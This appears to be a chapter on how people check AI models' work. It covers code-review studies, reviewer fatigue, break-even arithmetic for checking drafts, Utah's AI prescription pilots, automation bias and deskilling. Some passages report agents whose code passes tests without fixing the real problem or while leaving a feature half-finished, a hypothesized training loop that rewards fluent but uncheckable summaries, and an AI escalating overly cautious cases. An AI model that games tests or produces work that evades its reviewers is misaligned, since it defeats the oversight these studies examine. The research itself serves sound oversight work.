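Software development provides the most data on how people review an agent's finished work. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can comment on before someone merges it into the project or rejects it. Many of these reviews are public on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

People often use automated tests as a shortcut for checking an agent's code. Several people interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by AI. The Decoder reports that they would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, many because the code didn't fix the underlying problem. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably do better, but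 a 2026 model produced the half-finished feature in the WAYPOINT experiment.

Acceptance rates are weak evidence of quality unless the projects are comparable. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that people merged 87.4% of pull requests in which an agent's involvement was undisclosed, compared with 78.9% of those written by people. But within the same project, the agents' changes were 4 points less likely to be merged. Their overall rate was presumably higher because agents were more active in projects that accept most changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar finding that popular projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. It adds that many rejections happen because reviewers abandon a request or someone has already made the same change, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad.

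Defects found after merging are a better measure. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later changes that fixed a defect the original change had introduced. In data from the first half of 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged changes received such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). These figures leave out defects that nobody noticed and fixed in that time, so the true rates are higher for both. The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes to agents' work, so the extra defects didn't necessarily mean much extra programming for people.

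Researchers disagree about whether reviewers are becoming less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue grew, not because reviewers read more carefully.

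Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same gradual rise in approval but no decline in four measures of how reviewers worded their comments.

Other data point the opposite way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. This doesn't directly contradict Yu and colleagues, because more changes can get a review while each review becomes more cursory. But independent review looks more common for agents' work than for people's only if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. Otherwise, it looks less common. An office that wants an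 independent check should therefore ask someone other than the person who gave the agent the task to review the work.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents weaken people's ability to supervise them. They start from the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare cases that need them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse, because one person has to pursue the task and monitor it at the same time, follow more material than anyone can absorb, and keep answering prompts. People get tired, rely on shortcuts and may lose skills.

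They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the training will favour confident summaries over work that people can check. They propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent asks only when a decision needs judgement, and presents related actions together |
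| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody reviews work that they would benefit from approving |

There is good evidence that people's attention flags during long sessions. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals of dangerous commands fell by about two thirds as sessions got longer. But lapses of attention within a session differ from a lasting loss of ability. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, people accepted more and more wrong advice without getting worse at the task. We can't tell from the code reviews whether people lose skill over months or years, because nobody measured what the reviewers were able to find.

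Some of the remedies have better support than others. Planted errors clearly work as a measurement, since Anthropic's dangerous command was one. Reviewing work in batches is consistent with the results on checkpoints. Extra friction is harder to justify in general. WAYPOINT more than doubled the time developers spent on a plan without changing the test results, and the earlier experiments on making people answer first had mixed results. Setting limits in advance gave the weakest protection in Yan's study, because people left most of the decisions for later.

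Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it is running, and that the agent's abilities may change faster than people can adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that explanations can mislead and that no display can remove exhaustion or bad incentives. The third is that well-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety rules require supervision now.

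Anthropic's results pose a harder challenge, because they suggest that people should no longer handle most routine approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only as a supplement, for matters that don't need human judgement. But the automated check did so much better than people on clearly dangerous commands that asking people first is hard to defend. It still missed 11% of those commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that users may have little or no control over an automated reviewer. Employees would need some way to tell the reviewer, for instance, that emailing a client is never routine.

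The feedback loop remains a hypothesis, since Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence that it has happened. They recommend comparing users' approvals with an independent measure of quality before using the approvals in training. This comparison matters because the 1,053 testers approved 910 of the dangerous commands, so a company that treated approval as a sign of good work would have marked 86% of those commands as good.

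## Deciding how much to check and what it costs

Checking uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save. An office that has a model draft its reports can read every draft closely, skim them, read a sample, or send them out unread. If mistakes are serious enough, it may do best to have an employee write the reports without the model.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an employee needs an hour to write a report on a disputed claim, while the model drafts one in seconds. The office makes these estimates:

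| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| h | Time to write a report by hand | 60 minutes |
| e | Share of hand-written reports that are wrong | 3% |
| v | Time to check a draft | 15 minutes |
| p | Share of drafts that are wrong | 10% |
| c | Catch rate | 60% |
| f | Time to fix an error the employee catches | 30 minutes |
| L | Loss from an error that nobody catches | Varies |

Using the draft pays if its average cost per report is lower:

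v + pcf + p(1 − c)L < h + eL

The left side adds the time for checking, the time for fixing the errors the employee catches, and the losses from the errors the employee misses. The right side is the writing time plus the losses from the employee's own errors. With the office's estimates:

15 + 0.10 × 0.6 × 30 + 0.10 × 0.4 × L < 60 + 0.03L

16.8 + 0.04L < 60 + 0.03L

L < 4,320 minutes

Using the draft saves about 43 minutes per report but lets through one more error per hundred reports. It therefore saves the office time overall as long as each extra error creates less than about 72 hours of work.

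This limit depends heavily on the catch rate. At 70%, drafts and hand-written reports have the same 3% error rate, so using the draft is better however large the loss. At 25%, the advised employee's rate in the earlier office example, the limit drops to about 980 minutes, or 16 hours.

The same sums can show how thorough a check should be. Suppose that a five-minute skim catches 25% of the errors. The average cost per report, in minutes, is then:

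| Loss from a missed error | Send unread | Skim | Full check | Write by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | **6** | 10 | 19 | 62 |
| 5 hours | 30 | **28** | 29 | 69 |
| 20 hours | 120 | 96 | **65** | 96 |
| 100 hours | 600 | 456 | 257 | **240** |

Skimming is the best choice only when a missed error would lose the office between about four and five hours. If an error would lose less time than that, the office should send drafts unread, and if it would lose more, the full check is worth the extra ten minutes.

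The rule leaves out false alarms. If the employee needlessly spends half an hour reworking one good draft in ten, this adds only 2.7 minutes per report. Introducing errors matters much more. If the employee spoils one good draft in a hundred, the limit falls from 4,320 minutes to about 2,270.

It also leaves out the model's fee and the time people spend writing requests. L is an average, so it is a poor guide if a single error could ruin the business.

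### How long checking really takes

People can be badly wrong about how much time a model saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers on 246 real programming tasks and randomly chose for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

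The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but reviewing and cleaning up its output took just 9% of their time. They also spent time writing requests and waiting for answers. On average, they had worked for five years on their projects, which had over a million lines of code, so they knew a great deal that the AI didn't. Becker and colleagues warn that people working on small or unfamiliar projects might well have been faster with AI.

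That result is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Either result could be due to chance.

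The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which a bigger sample wouldn't have solved. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

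Checking can be quick when the checker already knows what the answer should be. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) describes several Norwegian newsrooms, some of which belong to organisations that help fund his research centre. At VG, the country's largest newspaper, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

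At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, a language model writes a short version of each finished story. An editor there estimates that the reporter can check it in a few seconds to two minutes, whereas writing it by hand takes three to five. About one in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point. At 15 to 20 stories a day, these estimates imply a small saving for the whole newsroom, between 15 and 90 minutes a day before counting the time spent on fixes, but nobody timed the work. Trattner thinks the check is quick because the reporter has just written the story, though he acknowledges that such a narrow task may also produce fewer errors.

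Office workers often have to check work they know much less about. Trattner cites a survey of 1,150 US employees by BetterUp and Stanford researchers on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. Recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. Both figures are people's own estimates, and the programming trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates.

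Even if the two hours are accurate, the sender shouldn't necessarily check everything. By the break-even rule, checking a draft beats sending it unread when:

pc(L − f) > v

With a loss of 120 minutes and the office's other figures, the 15-minute check saves the office time only if more than 28% of drafts are wrong. But skipping the check saves the sender 15 minutes, while a colleague loses the two hours if the draft is wrong, so the sender has a reason to skip it even when checking would save the office time. The office could reduce this problem by having recipients return faulty drafts to the sender instead of repairing them.

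Checking somebody else's draft can be slow because the checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or when to stop looking. Writers generally know when they have finished, according to Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, who describes this difference in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026). With a short list of things to confirm, such as the amount, the date and the rule that applies, the employee would at least know when to stop. Wilkins's conclusion that AI's mistakes cancel out its benefits at work goes well beyond the evidence. The Norwegian estimates point to a net benefit, as do METR's newer results, though weakly.

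### Checking less as the record grows

An office can't safely reduce its checks until it knows how often the model is wrong, and it has to check the model's work to find that out. One solution is to check everything at first, then reduce the checks in stages.

Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out three stages:

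| Patients | Physicians' check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | Review every case afterwards |
| Later patients | Review a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Accounts differ on the details. ABC News reports that two physicians approve each early prescription and that the later sample is 10% a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician and a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

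For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop a bad prescription. The biggest change comes after that, when the patient may already be using the cream by the time a physician sees the case. Acne is a sensible place to try this, since most mistakes will do little harm before someone corrects them.

How much can 100 or 500 patients without a serious problem prove? If the AI causes serious harm in a share p of cases, the chance of n cases in a row without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as excluded if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still possible is therefore the one that satisfies:

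(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without a failure, and about 0.6% after 500. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through 500 patients without an incident. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every problem. If they catch only 60%, the limits rise to 5% and 1%. The later cases must also resemble the earlier ones, and they may not if an app's first users are younger or healthier than those who follow.

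The agreement target is easier to test because disagreements are much more common than serious harm. An AI that physicians agree with 90% of the time has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. But a company can count agreement in more than one way.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how much this matters. Before the launch, the AI matched physicians in more than 99% of cases, according to company data reported in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months of use, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. In the other cases, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second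 physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

Doctronic's AI would therefore miss a 95% target by one measure and meet it by the other. The 91% is the safer figure because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the score but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. An office that plans to loosen its checks should decide what counts as agreement before it sees any results.

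An office should also start counting again when the system changes. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations by Doctronic's AI to be overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the AI to approve more. If it does, five months of results from the cautious version would be weaker evidence about the new one. Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows changes to the pilot's safety protocol only if every party signs. An office could require similar approval before a supplier replaces the model.

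Once an office checks only a sample, it can still measure errors but no longer corrects most of them. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a 10% sample contains one of the ten on average, and the other nine go uncorrected. The sample also has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all ten.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected to pilots of this type before Nolla's began, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The advocacy group's objection is strongest for rare and serious errors, because a sample will miss most of them, and weaker for common, mild ones, which a hundred cases a month will soon reveal. Reviewing every reported side effect, as Nolla plans to do, helps with harm that patients notice, but not when a patient gets the wrong cream and gives up on treatment without reporting a problem.

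The number of items checked matters more than the percentage checked. A tenth of 1,000 prescriptions is 100, but a tenth of a small office's 60 monthly claims is only six. If 5% of the claims were wrong, a sample of six would contain no errors about 74% of the time. The office would do better to check a fixed number, such as 40 claims a month, and also check all the very expensive ones.

### When output grows faster than review

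A model makes it cheap to produce more drafts, but the office has no more hours in which to read them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as follows:

Number of items × review time per item ≤ review time available

Say the employee has ten hours a week for checking. That is enough to give 40 drafts 15 minutes each. Now the office switches to a better model that makes half as many errors, and triples its output:

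| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per week | 40 | 120 |
| Share of drafts that are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong drafts | 4 | 6 |
| Checking time per draft | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Catch rate | 60% | 25% |
| Errors nobody catches | 1.6 | 4.5 |

The number of wrong drafts rises by half even though the model is twice as reliable. The number of errors that get through nearly triples, because the employee now only has time to skim. The office might still be better off, since it also produces three times as many good reports. But if each missed error does serious harm, the office should compare the number of errors as well as the rate.

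There is some evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who are given fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the workload keeps growing by a steady percentage. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time before they fall behind. Naito therefore prefers to limit incoming work, with a cap based on features that anybody can count, such as pages and citations. The preprint server arXiv set a similar limit in 2026, allowing each person two submissions a month.

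The calculation depends on assumed growth rates, and Naito applies it to institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and courts. An office that uses a model to write its own reports has the easier remedy of asking for fewer.

Using another model to do some of the checking, as VG does, also saves people time. Somebody must then verify the checking model, as Naito points out, but an office can estimate that model's catch rate from a sample of cases, so the extra work needn't grow as fast as the output.

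Even perfect checking wouldn't remove the delay if somebody has to act on each result. In an invented example, an AI reports 5,000 security flaws to the people who maintain a large collection of software. Someone has to write, test and release a repair for each genuine flaw, and after six months the maintainers have fixed 200, or 4% of the total. A more accurate AI would send them fewer false reports, but they would still have all the real flaws to fix.

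### Letting a program do the checking

A program can check some kinds of work at almost no cost, however much there is, so Naito leaves them out of the argument about review capacity.

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. If a model writes a program to convert foreign receipts, the office can run it on a thousand old receipts whose correct amounts an auditor has already established. The employee no longer has to read the code for conversion errors, but still has to check that the tests cover what matters. If all thousand receipts are in euros, the program may still fail on yen. The experiments on agent-written code showed that software can pass every test even when half the requested feature is missing.

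The employee should be especially careful when the model has written the tests too. If the model's code wrongly uses the exchange rate from the day of the claim instead of the day of the purchase, its tests will probably use the same rate, and the code will pass. An employee who reads a few of the expected answers in the tests has a good chance of noticing the mistake, even without understanding the code.

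Proof checkers do a similar job for mathematics, and they cover every case instead of a selection. Lean, the best known, is a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small core program checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. If it accepts the proof, a mathematician doesn't have to read the steps, even if they run to thousands of lines. The mathematician still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check the list of assumptions, which Lean can print, in case the author has added an unproved one.

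It is easy to write a correct proof of the wrong statement by accident. Suppose the office wants a proof that its software never lets employees overspend, and the model writes this as "the allowance minus the spending is never below zero". If the amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which can't be negative, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the statement is true however much people spend. Lean will accept the proof, and only somebody who knows how Lean defines subtraction will see that it doesn't show that the software prevents overspending.

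Most office work needs some checks that a program can do and some that require judgment. A program can add up a claim, compare the dates and look for duplicates, but it can't decide whether a dinner had a business purpose. If the program takes five hours to write and saves five minutes of checking per claim, then after 60 claims it has saved as much time as it took to write. The office should then measure the employee's catch rate again, because the program will have removed the easy errors and the employee may catch far fewer than 60% of the ones that remain.

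## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

A catch rate can fall after the office has measured it. Attention drops during long monitoring, people miss rare errors more often than common ones, and skills fade when nobody uses them. These problems need different remedies. A break may help an employee who has been reading claims for two hours, but it won't restore a skill that has faded from disuse.

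### Long sessions and rare errors

Psychologists call the drop in attention the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the first major laboratory studies to Mackworth, who found in 1948 that people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched for them. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the drop typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it within the first 15. Its cause is still unsettled, according to *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026). People may use up a limited mental resource, or they may get bored and let their minds wander.

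A lower catch rate can also reflect either of two changes in behaviour. Suppose the employee starts the day by querying 60% of the model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and ends it by querying only 45% of the wrong ones. If the employee still queries 10% of the right answers, they have become worse at telling right from wrong, which researchers call a loss of sensitivity. If they now query only 5% of the right answers, they can tell the two apart about as well as before but want stronger evidence before they object. Rest seems the natural remedy for lost sensitivity, while a reminder of the harm a missed error can do might be enough to make an overcautious employee speak up. The office has to count needless queries as well as missed errors to know which remedy it needs.

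People who watch for rare targets respond more slowly and miss a larger share of them than people who watch for frequent ones, and the effect grows with time on the task, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. A more accurate model may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, which lowers the employee's catch rate from 60% to 30%. The errors that get through fall from 4 per hundred claims to 1.4. The office is still better off, but only 0.8 would have got through at the old catch rate.

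The laboratory results may overstate the problem for office work. Attention drops more when signals are brief, but an expense claim stays on the screen until the employee decides.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

People can miss errors even when errors are common. Dratsch and colleagues tested this on 27 radiologists, as described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

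| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated and didn't come from a language model or any other working AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that they were wrong far more often than those from systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The figures of about 80% come from mammograms with correct suggestions, which may have helped the radiologists, so the gap doesn't measure how much incorrect suggestions lowered their performance from its unaided level.

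A smaller experiment did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, and on some of them an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each group made only 30 of these readings with the AI and 30 without it, so the lack of any change among the very experienced readers may be luck. Still, both experiments suggest that expertise protects people from bad advice.

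General training in AI is probably a poor substitute for such expertise. Sánchez describes a trial with a language model in which all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Those who received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

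An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. An office that uses a model to highlight suspicious claims should therefore test how well employees catch the bad claims that the model misses.

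### Losing an old skill

If expertise protects against a model's errors, an office needs to know whether working with the model erodes that expertise. The classic argument that it does comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the irony of automation in a 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Operators lose practice but still have to take over when the system fails, which requires more skill than routine operation because something unusual has happened. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, while their successors never learn them that way.

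The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI, an image system rather than a language model, that marks possible growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate of the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

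The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect detection. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate, so it can't explain the drop. Detection of advanced adenomas, which matter more, didn't change.

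Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
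| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors only while it was on. Nearly all of the lasting improvement suggested by the 36.3% disappeared when the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, a slight rise, or anything in between, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. The AI also hadn't improved their detection while they used it, and people who get little from a tool may not come to depend on it.

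*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study covered a single hospital and that its researchers included developers of the AI.

The Japanese doctors practiced without AI in the other rooms, and the Polish doctors also worked without it on some days. Mixing aided and unaided work therefore doesn't obviously explain why one group declined and the other didn't. The evidence as a whole makes loss of skill plausible but doesn't establish that it usually happens.

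### Failing to learn a new one

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. An office could have both problems at once if a veteran hasn't judged a claim unaided for years and a recruit has never done so.

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a programming task with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the programming task about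 two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Errors may have been good teachers. The engineers without AI ran into more of them and had to resolve them alone, which Anthropic, where the researchers work, suggests as the reason for their better scores. It also describes how 24 of the people with AI used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
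| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and took about 22 minutes, compared with 25 for those without it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may have been more inclined to write their own code.

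*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with GPT-5. People worked on a series of problems with or without the model, which gave complete answers on request. The researchers then removed the model without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up.

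| Experiment | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second row gives the better estimate of the effect on fractions. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment screened everyone before they got any help, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. That experiment's difference in skipping could be due to chance.

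These results probably show missed practice more than lost ability. The people without AI had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems themselves and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again the next day. The participants' pay didn't depend on right answers, so an employee with a job to keep might give up less easily than they did.

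How people used GPT-5 again mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. People who had access but didn't use it solved 89%. They had no more help than the people without access, so the difference must come from the kind of person who chooses not to use AI, or from chance. Self-selection could also explain part of the advantage of asking for hints.

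Better evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigned the type of help. Liu and colleagues cite work by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse when they no longer had it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. An office could adapt this by having new employees judge claims themselves and letting them ask the model about the rules but not for a decision.

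None of this shows what happens over a career. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), this is because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data covers huge numbers of people but doesn't show what they have learned.

### What it costs to pay for attention

A skilled, rested employee may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, argue that getting employees to check becomes more expensive as the model improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

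In an invented example, a careful check costs the employee $1 worth of effort and catches half of the model's errors. The office can't see how hard the employee is working, so it pays a bonus for every claim that turns out right. An employee who approves everything unread still gets the bonus whenever the model is right. Checking therefore raises the chance of a bonus only by half of the model's error rate, and it pays for the employee only if:

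Bonus × error rate × 50% ≥ $1

| Model's error rate | Smallest sufficient bonus | Average payment per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $19 |
| 1% | $200 | $199 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $1,999 |

Nearly all of this money rewards the employee for the model's work. Suppose an error costs the office $500. At a 1% error rate, a check saves $2.50 on average and takes only $1 of effort, but the office would have to pay $199 to get it done, so it would do better to accept the errors. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that a company might even prefer a less reliable model because it keeps people engaged. More practically, the article suggests choosing a model whose weak spots are predictable, so that people know where to look.

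Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that when reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the amount needed to keep them attentive rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Spot checks or a prize for a perfect month may slow this rise, but they don't stop it.

The proof assumes that employees care only about pay and effort, and that the office can't fine them for mistakes. Many people also check because they take pride in their work, so few offices would face sums close to those in the table. Still, people in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made less effort after a confident prediction, which suggests that reviewers are tempted to put less effort into checking.

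### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Low effort, rare errors | Tested as a measurement; theory supports them as an incentive |
| Rotation and breaks | Fading attention | Indirect |
| Periods of unaided work | Fading skills | Indirect and mixed |
| Feedback on outcomes | Trusting the model in the wrong cases | Correlations across experiments |
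| Comprehension audits | Approval without understanding | Proposed only |

**Planted errors.** Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong answers among those the employee reviews and paying a bonus for each one caught. If the office plants an error in 5% of claims, checking catches half of them, and each catch earns $40, then checking a claim earns the employee 5% × 50% × $40 = $1 on average. That covers the effort however accurate the model is, because the office sets the rate of planted errors. Planting errors would also make errors more common, which might help people notice the real ones.

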